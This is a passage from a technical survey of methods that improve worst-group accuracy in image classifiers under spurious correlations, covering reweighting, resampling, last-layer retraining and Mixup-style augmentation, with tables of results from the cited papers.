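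Every step adds a combination of the training images $x_i$ to the parameters. The weights $q_i$ affect how much of each image is added, but they cannot move the parameters in any other direction. If no training image is a combination of the others, exactly one reachable setting of the parameters fits every label, so any weighting that drives the training loss to zero must end there. In a test on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The proof extends to very wide networks with squared loss, as long as each weight converges to a positive value. Real image networks are narrower, and most training runs stop earlier, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't predict what any given network will do.

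### What restores the effect

If the weights lose their effect because the model fits every training example, the remedy is to prevent that fit by stopping training early or strongly penalizing large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues tried both in 2019, stopping after a single pass through the data and using a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

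| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Without reweighting, both remedies make ERM worse. A model that cannot fit every training image fails on those whose errors add least to the loss, and the weights change which images those are. The CelebA results fit the theory closely. Group DRO did no better than ERM after long training, but 49 to 63 points better with either remedy. The Waterbirds results fit less well, because Group DRO did 17 points better than ERM even though both models classified every training image correctly. Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some influence in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers.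 ResNet-50 has this step, but so did the CelebA model, so batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

The penalty has to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse before the weights can matter. Zhai and colleagues prove for wide networks with squared loss that if a penalised model still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of plain ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of the weights, probably because it does not stop the scores from growing. They also point out that the real strength of a weight depends on the size of the penalty and the length of training, so a nominal weight of 29.3 can have very different effects in two training runs.

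Later work has looked for a loss under which weights still matter once the model fits the training data perfectly. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy rather than the size of the network. If the loss for large margins falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$ instead, an example with weight $w$ needs a margin $w^{1/\alpha}$ times as large for the same weighted loss. With $\alpha=2$, a blond man's weight of 29.3 requires 5.4 times the margin, however large the margins become. The theory covers linear models. In experiments, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Zhai and colleagues describe a related approach that changes the model's scores by group during training. Multiplying the scores changes the final model, while adding a constant to them affects only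 the course of training, for the same reason that $\ln w$ fades.

How much this fading matters depends on the training run. Zhai and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from 2021 and concluded that reweighting methods could not significantly improve on ERM in real applications, even with early stopping. But the gains have held up on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the Group DRO scores that Jo and colleagues report in 2026 are within a point of those from 2019. POTER's weights are fixed during training and enter the loss like any others, so their effect should fade under the same conditions. Its image models were trained on randomly cropped and flipped pictures, which makes it harder to fit the training data exactly.

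## Oversampling, undersampling and retraining the last layer

Reweighting changes how much an image counts when the network sees it, while oversampling changes how often the network sees it. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $f_g$ of the training set and should make up a share $a_g$. Weighted sampling draws from the group with probability $a_g$ and leaves the loss alone. Loss weighting draws from it with probability $f_g$ and multiplies the loss by $a_g/f_g$. If $\nabla\bar{\ell}_g$ is the group's average gradient, which sets the direction and size of a training step, the expected gradient of one draw is the same for both methods:

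$$\underbrace{\sum_g a_g\,\nabla\bar{\ell}_g}_{\text{weighted sampling}}=\underbrace{\sum_g f_g\cdot\frac{a_g}{f_g}\,\nabla\bar{\ell}_g}_{\text{loss weighting}}$$

The two methods would therefore produce the same model if training took very small steps and used every image in each step. In practice, the steps are larger and each uses a small random batch of images, and the results can differ a lot.

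### Noise, repetition and tiny updates

The first difference is noise. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compare the variance of the two gradients. For a single parameter, and with identical gradients within each group, it is

$$V_{\text{sampling}}=\sum_g a_g(\nabla\ell_g)^2-\Big(\sum_g a_g\nabla\ell_g\Big)^2,\qquad V_{\text{weighting}}=\sum_g\frac{a_g^2}{f_g}(\nabla\ell_g)^2-\Big(\sum_g a_g\nabla\ell_g\Big)^2$$

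Loss weighting multiplies each group's term in the first sum by the group's weight, which is 29.3 for blond men when CelebA's four groups count equally. A random batch of 128 photographs contains one blond man on average, and a third of all batches contain none. The network learns nothing about the group from those batches, and in the others the gradient from each photograph of a blond man is multiplied by 29.3. A balanced sampler instead puts about 32 blond men in every batch.

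An and colleagues show the consequence with a loss that has two minima. The better one belongs to a group that should count for 60% but supplies only 10% of the data, so its weight is 6. Under their stability condition, the largest usable learning rate (the factor that scales each step) is 2 for sampling and one third for weighting. At a rate of 0.5, a weighted run that started beside the better minimum ended in the worse one, while a sampled run stayed near the better one. Lowering the rate only partly solves the problem. They prove that even with small steps, weighted training is more likely to end up at the worse minimum if the group is rare enough.

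Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, reach the opposite practical conclusion. They weight each image by the inverse of its class's share among images with the same attribute value. To keep training stable, they scale the weights so that the largest is 10. If the weights originally ran from 1 to 200, the common images now have a weight of 0.05, and most training updates are tiny. They address this with annealing, which starts all images at the same weight and gradually moves each weight to its final value. The best settings they list use annealing on only one of their four datasets.

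The large ratio between the weights causes both the instability and the tiny updates. The rare images need a lower learning rate than the common ones, so a single rate is either too high for the rare images or too low for the common ones. Sampling avoids this problem, but it repeats the rare images. Do and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets where they controlled the share of images that go against the correlation. The table gives test accuracy.

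| Dataset | Share against the correlation | ERM | Weighted sampling | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 0.5% | 80.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (objects under image noise) | 0.5% | 28.0% | 31.0% | 36.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 59.3% | 69.9% | 70.3% |
| Biased CelebA (hair colour and gender) | 0.5% | 77.4% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
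| Biased CelebA | 5% | 86.4% | 86.9% | 87.8% |

They conclude that loss weighting consistently works better, although sampling did as well or better on Colored MNIST. On the other two datasets, loss weighting has a large advantage only when there are very few exceptions. At 0.5%, Biased CelebA has 200 exceptions among 40,000 photographs. A balanced sampler takes half its draws from those 200, so it shows each one about 100 times per pass and about 16,000 times over the 160 passes of training. At 5%, it shows each exception only about ten times per pass, and the gap between the methods shrinks from 8 points to 1. The learning curves on Corrupted CIFAR-10 are also consistent with heavy repetition hurting sampling, which improved quickly and then declined, while weighting improved slowly and kept improving.

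### Oversampling on CIFAR-10S

Wang and colleagues had already encountered the repetition problem with CIFAR-10S, their version of CIFAR-10 with five mostly colour and five mostly grey classes. Each class has 5,000 training images, only 250 of them in its rarer colour type. The test set includes every image once in colour and once in grey. A model that ignores colour should do well on both versions, so mean accuracy on this test set also measures bias.

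They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from scratch for 200 passes over the training data. They oversampled by drawing images with replacement so that every combination of class and colour appeared equally often.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 0.101 |
| One output per class and colour, corrected for training shares | 90.3% | 0.040 |
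| Domain-independent, using only the classifier for the image's own colour type | 88.9% | 0.069 |
| Domain-independent, adding both classifiers' scores | 92.0% | 0.004 |

Oversampling raised accuracy by 0.6 points, with 95% intervals of 0.3 and 0.4 points on the two accuracies, so the gain is barely distinguishable from noise. Both networks reached zero training loss, the condition under which loss weights also lose their effect. The result also depended on augmentation with random crops and mirror images, which make each repeated image slightly different. Without augmentation, the oversampled network's accuracy fell to 79.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on repeated images, but they give no figure for ERM without augmentation. ERM would probably have lost accuracy too, so we don't know how much of the fall comes from oversampling.

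The most successful method, domain-independent training, puts two ten-way classifiers on top of shared features, one trained on colour images and the other on grey images. To classify a new image, it adds the two classifiers' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total. The colour classifier tends to give higher scores to the five classes that are mostly in colour, and the grey classifier to the other five. Adding the scores largely cancels these opposite biases, which would explain why accuracy was only 88.9% when using just the classifier that matched the image's type, colour or grey. Adversarial training penalises features that a second classifier can use to predict whether the image was in colour, but it also made the features less informative about the objects.

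Repeating rare images does the most harm when they are few and unlike the common ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced the grey images with ImageNet photographs of the same classes, which were less similar to the originals, oversampling stopped helping. It scored 78.6%, compared with 79.4% for ERM and 83.5% for domain-independent training, because the network overfitted the few ImageNet pictures it saw repeatedly. On CelebA, which has many more images and a milder skew, oversampling did best. Its mean average precision over 34 attributes, with men and women weighted equally, was 77.6%, compared with 74.7% for ERM and 76.3% for domain-independent training.

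### Undersampling

Undersampling avoids both large weights and repeated images by discarding data. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network can learn from so little data, comparing seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. All image models were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with standard deviations.

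| Method | Training labels used | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | class | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 85.5 ± 1.0% |
| Just Train Twice | class | 75.6 ± 7.7% | 85.6 ± 0.2% |
| Sampling balanced by class | class | 82.9 ± 2.2% | 86.1 ± 0.7% |
| Undersampling by class | class | 79.9 ± 3.3% | 82.4 ± 1.7% |
| Sampling balanced by group | class and attribute | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 87.6 ± 1.6% |
| Undersampling by group | class and attribute | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 89.1 ± 1.1% |
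| Group DRO | class and attribute | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 87.1 ± 3.4% |

The three methods that use attribute labels are statistically tied on both datasets, so discarding more than 95% of the images did not measurably harm the worst group. But undersampling by class can discard minority images by chance, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it.

ERM does surprisingly well here, with a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 41% to 48% in the 2019 experiments. The most likely reason is that the final model was selected from many versions by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Selecting by average validation accuracy instead lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points, averaged over the four datasets. The drop was 17.2 points for group-balanced sampling and 10.4 for undersampling by group. Much of the apparent benefit of a training method can therefore come from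 the group labels in the validation set.

Undersampling differs more clearly from the other methods in that it depends less on early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters. Without these, worst-group accuracy, again averaged over the image and text datasets, fell by 12 points for group-balanced sampling, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for undersampling. This is probably because sampling frequencies, like loss weights, do not affect the max-margin boundary that long training approaches, whereas undersampling removes some of the images that determine that boundary. Undersampling is also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass compared with 33 for group-balanced sampling.

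When training stops early, balanced sampling behaves partly like undersampling. After $k$ draws from a common group of $N$ images, the expected number of different images the network has seen is $N\left(1-(1-1/N)^k\right)$. On CelebA, one balanced pass shows it about 44% of the non-blond photographs and each blond man 29 times. (Idrissi and colleagues give 44% for three passes, but their formula gives 83%.)

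On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, undersampling reached 68.9% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 78.0% for Group DRO. The spurious words occur in only a small part of the dataset, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that discarding most of the sentences to remove a mild correlation does more harm than good.

### Why discarding data can help the worst group

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain why discarding data can reduce error on the worst-performing group, even though standard learning theory predicts that more data should lower a classifier's error. Their explanation is based on the outermost points of each group. They study linear max-margin classifiers, whose boundary lies halfway between the two classes' nearest points, so only extreme examples affect it. In a large sample from a Gaussian (bell-shaped)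 distribution, the extremes lie further out than in a small one.

Suppose two classes differ along one normally distributed feature, with means at −4 and +4 and a standard deviation of 1. The common class, at −4, has 10,000 examples, and its highest value is typically about 3.85 above its mean. The rare class, at +4, has 100 examples, and its lowest value is typically about 2.5 below its mean. A boundary halfway between these two extremes is at 0.67 instead of 0, which is too close to the rare class and raises its error rate from 0.003% to 0.04%. Cutting the common class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to 0 on average. If the feature were uniformly distributed between fixed limits, both classes would nearly reach their limits at any sample size, so discarding data would not help.

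Imbalanced groups tilt the boundary instead of shifting it. Suppose the waterbirds form two clouds of points, a large one for birds on water and a small one for birds on land. The background separates their centres by a distance $2\lVert\psi\rVert$. If the large cloud extends at least that much further from its centre than the small one does, it covers the small cloud completely. The birds on land are then never the outermost points of their class, and the classifier is the same as if they were missing from the training set. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that ERM converges to the shortcut under a condition of this kind, and to the classifier that ignores the background when the distributions are uniform.

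Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used in this analysis, classes Gaussian tails as light. The analysis did not include truly heavy-tailed distributions, although its result is often described as being about heavy tails. The theorem's condition is also restrictive. With groups of 3,498 and 56 images, as in Waterbirds, Gaussian extremes differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, so the theorem covers only backgrounds that shift the features by less than that. In a trained ResNet-50, the strongest features had tails unlike those of a uniform distribution. This makes the mechanism plausible for real networks but does not show how much of undersampling's success the mechanism explains.

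### Bias Mimicking

Even if discarding images helps, the discarded ones still contain information about what birds or hair look like. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022), in *Bias Mimicking*, remove the correlation while still using every image. Class and attribute are independent whenever the attribute has the same distribution in every class:

$$P(a\mid y)=P(a\mid y')\ \text{for all classes } y,y'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(y\mid a)=P(y)$$

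The groups therefore do not need to be equal in size. For each class $c$, the method builds a version of the training set that keeps every image of $c$ and undersamples the other classes until their attribute shares match those of $c$. It solves a small optimisation problem to keep as many images as possible.

In CelebA, 94.3% of blond people are women. The version built around the blond class keeps all 24,267 blond people, all 71,629 non-blond women and 4,342 of the non-blond men, so that women make up 94.3% of both classes. The other version keeps all 138,503 non-blond people, 1,387 blond men and 1,486 blond women, so that women make up 51.7% of both classes. Together, the two versions contain every photograph, and neither contains duplicates.

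Each version trains its own yes-or-no output, such as "blond or not", and all the outputs share one set of features. Because the outputs are trained on different data, their scores are not comparable. The method therefore fits a final classifier on the original, skewed data, without letting this step change the features.

Qraitem and colleagues tested it on hair colour in a more skewed version of CelebA, on CIFAR-10S, and on two gender-recognition tasks from UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with age or race as the second attribute. They report that it improves accuracy on underrepresented groups by more than 3% on average over other sampling methods. Its average accuracy on these groups was 87.0%, compared with 69.2% for ERM and 85.8% for Group DRO.

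Most of Bias Mimicking's gain may come from one dataset. On CIFAR-10S, it beat loss weighting by more than 10 points, which alone adds over 2.5 points to an average of four results. Loss weighting failed there at the usual learning rate of 0.1 and needed a rate of 0.0001, much as the analysis by An and colleagues would predict. On CelebA, plain undersampling scored 88.5% on the minority groups and Bias Mimicking about 87%, a difference within the margin of error. On two further CelebA tasks, smiling and black hair, Bias Mimicking averaged 90.0% and loss weighting 90.2%.

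Keeping more images helps somewhat. When Qraitem and colleagues kept only a quarter of the images the method would normally retain, mean group accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.7% on the age task and from 90.8% to 89.9% on CelebA. The method requires a group label for every training image, and Qraitem and colleagues leave open how to handle a class that appears with only one value of the attribute.

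### Retraining the last layer

All these methods train the whole network on rebalanced data, which is unnecessary if an ordinary network already recognises the bird but gives the background too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this by training ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey.

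| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land correctly classified 94% of the birds in its worse class when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a class is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If the two scores add up, changing the last layer's weights can remove the background's effect.

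Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the original data.
2. Remove the last layer and freeze the rest, which turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z=f(x)$, 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50.
3. Take a small set of images that the network was not trained on, and undersample it until all groups are equal in size.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, from the features to the class labels of this set, with a penalty on large weights.
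5. Use the regression as the new last layer.

With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, and $R$ measuring the size of the weights $W$, step 4 solves

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\ell(Wz_i+b,\,y_i)+\lambda R(W)$$

where $D$ is the balanced set and $b$ an offset for each class. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes these weights as defining the importance of each feature for a particular class. The penalty matters because the balanced set is small. Balancing the standard validation sets leaves 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA, fewer than the number of features.

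Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on held-out images works much better than reusing the training images. This is probably because the network has memorised the exceptions in its training images, so their features already indicate the right class and do not show how it treats new exceptions. Retraining the layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also refit the last layer of an ERM-trained ResNet-50 on group-balanced data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost the same when they compressed the 2,048 features to four, from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. Apparently, a few directions in the features are enough to separate the classes in every group.

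Retraining the last layer can only use information that the features contain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit with pictures that pair an easy handwritten digit (0 or 1) with a harder image that defines the class. When digit and class were perfectly correlated in the training images, the networks misclassified every picture that broke the pattern. A retrained last layer could still recover the class when the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They instead retrain on selected features from all layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious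 Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), linear classifiers on fixed features also become more robust after whitening, which removes the correlations between features and gives them equal variance.

### Is the problem in the features or the classifier?

Yang and colleagues tested the features and the final classifier separately in their benchmark of 20 methods. They trained each in three ways (ordinary training, balanced sampling and inverse-size weights) and compared the combinations on twelve datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, grouped by the main problem in each dataset.

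| Main problem in the dataset | Balancing the features | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Attribute values missing from training | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

Under spurious correlation, the whole gain came from the classifier, as Kirichenko and colleagues would predict. Attribute imbalance means that some attribute values are rare without being tied to a class, as when a medical dataset has few images from one group of patients. The network then has few examples of how the classes look in that group, and retraining the last layer cannot make up for that. Only balanced features helped in this case, and only by about one point. When an attribute value was missing, neither remedy worked, because the training data had no examples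 of it to balance.

Features learned from balanced data may still help against a spurious correlation, despite the loss of 0.3 points. By default, the benchmark assumes that attribute labels are unavailable, so it probably balanced the data by class rather than by group. On Waterbirds, that would even out the numbers of landbirds and waterbirds but leave 95% of each on the matching background, so the features would be as likely to encode the background as before. Bias Mimicking balances by group while it learns the features, then fits its final classifier on the skewed data. It still gained almost 18 points over ERM on minority groups, and balancing the final classifier as well added less than one point on CelebA.

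## Augmentation and synthetic minority images

Oversampling repeats the same 56 images of waterbirds on land, while augmentation changes the images. Crops and flips vary an existing photograph, Mixup and LISA blend two photographs, and image generators can make new pictures for a group that has too few. Crops and flips mainly prevent memorisation. Weakening the correlation between class and attribute requires deliberately choosing which images to blend or generate.

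### Crops and flips

Random crops and mirror images make repeated photographs harder to memorise, which is why oversampling on CIFAR-10S depended on them. But these transformations don't change the group sizes or the correlation between bird type and background, because a mirrored waterbird on land is still a waterbird on land. A tight crop could strengthen the shortcut if it removes the bird and leaves a picture of water labelled "waterbird".

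Transformations that raise average accuracy can also lower accuracy on particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun added random crops to the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and its test accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%. A transformation may preserve the label for one class but not for another. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2023), Kirichenko and colleagues found that most of the affected classes were ambiguous, appeared together in the same pictures or differed only in fine detail. For these classes, augmentation pushes the model towards one of two closely related labels, and part of the measured loss in accuracy arises because ImageNet allows only one correct label per picture.

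A small study of museum photographs found a similar shift in predictions. In *Bias mitigation techniques in image classification*, Ortiz Pablo, Badri and colleagues (2023) trained a network to label faces from the 19th and 20th centuries as male or female. Random flips, rotations, shifts and contrast changes left accuracy about the same (78.0%, compared with 78.5% without them). However, the share of faces labelled female exceeded the share labelled male by 16 points with augmentation, compared with 4 points without it. The true difference in the collection was about 5 points. The spread over training runs was 8 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Moving the decision threshold reduced the difference to under 2 points and gave an accuracy of 80.1%, which suggests augmentation had shifted the network's scores without making them less informative.

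### Why random mixing keeps the correlation

Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda=0.7$, the training image is a gull at 70% strength overlaid with a sparrow at 30%, and its label is 70% waterbird and 30% landbird. The weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta distribution, usually a symmetric one with a single parameter $\alpha$. Most images are almost unmixed when $\alpha$ is small and close to an even mix when it is large.

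The backgrounds mix in the same proportions as the birds. Let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let $a$ be 1 for a water background and 0 for land. For two images drawn independently,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{y},\tilde{a})=\left(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\right)\mathrm{Cov}(y,a)$$

The variances of $\tilde{y}$ and $\tilde{a}$ shrink by the same factor, so their correlation does not change (0.87 on Waterbirds).

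LISA, from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, uses the same formula but restricts the pairs. For each batch of images, it picks one of two rules at random:

- Same class, different attribute: a waterbird on water mixes with a waterbird on land. The label stays "waterbird" while the background varies.
- Same attribute, different class: a waterbird on land mixes with a landbird on land. The background stays the same while the label varies.

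Under the first rule, every mixture contains one water background and one land background. If $\lambda$ has a symmetric distribution, the amount of water in the mixture is distributed identically for waterbirds and landbirds. Under the second rule, the mixed label has the same distribution on land as on water. Background and label are therefore uncorrelated in the mixed images under either rule.

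Yao and colleagues also tested how well the background could be predicted from the trained model's output scores. On Waterbirds, the predictions were correct for 95.0% of images with ERM, 94.5% with Mixup and 90.3% with LISA. Predicting the background from the true class alone would be correct for about 68% of images in the whole dataset, so LISA's scores still contained a good deal of information about the background.

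### Is it the mixing or the choice of pairs?

The pairing rules also change how often each group appears. The first image of a pair comes from the original data, but its partner has to come from a particular group, often a rare one. Counting both images of each pair gives the following shares for Waterbirds:

| Group | Original data | Same class, different background | Same background, different class | Both rules equally often |
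|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.4% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.4% | 12.9% | 25.7% |
| waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.6% | 37.1% | 24.3% |
| waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.6% | 12.9% | 12.3% |

LISA is also a form of oversampling, because waterbirds on land appear 21 times as often as in the original data, which is close to their inverse-frequency weight.

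In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) separated the effect of mixing images from the effect of resampling them. They selected pairs by the same kinds of rules as selective mixup but left the images unmixed, dropping half of them at random to keep the batch size the same. On Waterbirds, the pairing rules ranked similarly with and without mixing, and the best one did no better than group-balanced sampling. Plain Mixup did worse than ERM. They concluded that selecting pairs helped on this dataset entirely because of resampling.

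Mixing did help on another of Teney and colleagues' datasets, yearbook portraits from different decades. Blending only images of the same class, which leaves the class shares unchanged, clearly beat ERM, and adding class-balanced sampling worked best. When the researchers swapped the training and test periods, so that the test data were no longer more balanced than the training data, the methods that had helped became harmful.

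The comparison by Yao and colleagues appears to give mixing more credit. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Upweighting small groups | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Mixup | 56.2% | 46.4% |
| Mixup with upweighting | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Mixing within each group | 68.0% | 58.3% |
| Mixing within each group, with upweighting | 87.1% | 87.8% |
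| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% |

LISA leads upweighting by only 1.2 points on Waterbirds but by 6 points on CelebA, where any kind of mixing seems to add to what upweighting achieves. One plausible reason is that mixing keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, and weights lose their effect once the fit is perfect. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) note in *On Mixup Training* that a network trained with Mixup rarely receives the same image twice, and that its training loss stays well above that of ordinary training. But the ERM and upweighting figures in the LISA comparison are identical to those Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019, so the baselines were probably not rerun. The experiment by Teney and colleagues is a better test of the mechanism because they ran every method in one code base, with nine random seeds.

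### Accuracy and calibration on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues included ERM, Mixup and LISA in their benchmark, and they report calibration as well as accuracy. They chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the figures are best cases. Each cell below gives average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and ECE, in that order.

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
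| Waterbirds | 84.1 / 69.1 / 12.9 | 89.5 / 78.2 / 7.0 | 92.8 / 88.7 / 5.4 |
| CelebA | 95.1 / 62.6 / 3.3 | 95.4 / 57.8 / 2.5 | 92.6 / 86.5 / 7.7 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 91.3 / 82.6 / 6.3 | 91.6 / 81.0 / 2.3 | 89.5 / 84.1 / 25.4 |
| NICO++ (60 classes in six settings) | 84.5 / 37.6 / 10.4 | 84.0 / 42.7 / 2.5 | 84.7 / 42.7 / 11.9 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on swapped backgrounds) | 88.4 / 81.0 / 5.8 | 88.5 / 82.4 / 3.3 | 86.2 / 76.1 / 4.2 |
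| Living17 (unfamiliar kinds of animals) | 28.2 / 8.7 / 53.5 | 29.8 / 9.3 / 34.6 | 29.8 / 11.3 / 30.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 78.2 / 68.9 / 3.4 | 78.3 / 68.1 / 3.6 | 77.9 / 70.4 / 4.0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 86.9 / 50.2 / 8.6 | 81.9 / 37.4 / 16.1 | 79.2 / 75.6 / 21.5 |
| CXRMultisite (pneumonia, two sources) | 98.3 / 0.0 / 0.3 | 98.3 / 0.0 / 0.3 | 98.3 / 0.0 / 8.9 |

ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so their worst group is simply the worst class.

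Mixup lowered ECE on six of the nine datasets but did not reliably help the worst group. On CelebA it had better ECE and average accuracy than ERM, but worst-group accuracy fell by almost 5 points. On Waterbirds it gained 9 points, whereas Yao et al. and Teney et al. both found that it did harm there. The ERM baseline in the benchmark varied by 4.7 points between runs, and because Mixup leaves the correlation unchanged, there is no reason to expect a gain that large.

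LISA raised worst-group accuracy on seven datasets, by 25 points on CheXpert and 24 on CelebA, but it also raised ECE on six. On CelebA, LISA lowered worst-class precision from 76.4% to 65.1%, while Mixup raised it to 78.5%. LISA substantially improved all three measures only on Waterbirds. Half of the Waterbirds test set comes from minority groups, so correcting errors on these groups can also reduce overconfidence across the whole test set. CelebA's test set is as skewed as its training set, so a model trained on balanced groups no longer matches the test distribution.

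ECE can be misleading when read alone. In the CXRMultisite row, the ERM model never predicts pneumonia, but its ECE is close to zero and its predictions are right for 98.3% of the patients.

LISA's gains also require attribute labels for the training images. In runs without these labels, its results on Waterbirds and CelebA were identical to Mixup's, because it could no longer choose image pairs by attribute.

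### What soft labels do to confidence

An ordinary label puts all the probability on one class, so cross-entropy keeps falling as the network grows more confident in that class. Training on mixtures penalises extreme confidence because a mixed label splits the probability between classes. If the label is 70% waterbird and 30% landbird, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts 70% waterbird, and it rises to 1.39 when the network predicts 99%.

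Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether Mixup's calibration benefit came from the labels or the blended images. On several image datasets, full Mixup gave a clearly lower ECE than ordinary training. When they blended the images but kept the hard label of whichever image contributed more, the benefit disappeared. Calibration was best with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. At larger values, overconfidence kept falling, but ECE rose because the networks became underconfident.

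When two images of different classes are mixed with weights drawn from a Beta distribution, the larger share of the label averages 90% at $\alpha=0.2$ and 69% at $\alpha=2$, LISA's default in the benchmark. This softening probably contributes to LISA's ECE of 25.4 on MetaShift. LISA's accuracy there is 89.5%, so overconfidence can account for at most 10.5 points of the ECE, even if the model gave every answer 100% confidence. At least 14.9 points must come from underconfidence. The softening can come only from LISA's pairs of different classes, because its same-class pairs keep hard labels.

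Later tests found more limits to Mixup's benefit:

- *Ensembles.* Averaging several networks also lowers confidence. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that adding Mixup worsened calibration with all three ensemble methods tested, because the two sources of underconfidence add up. Applying Mixup only to classes on which the network was overconfident solved the problem.
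- *Dissimilar images.* A blend of two very different pictures may resemble neither class, or it may resemble a third. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, prove that the probability of a wrong mixed label is at least $\min(\lambda,1-\lambda)\,W/R$, where $W$ is the distance between the two classes' distributions and $R$ the largest distance between any two images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixing only the more similar pairs gave better calibration than mixing only the less similar ones.
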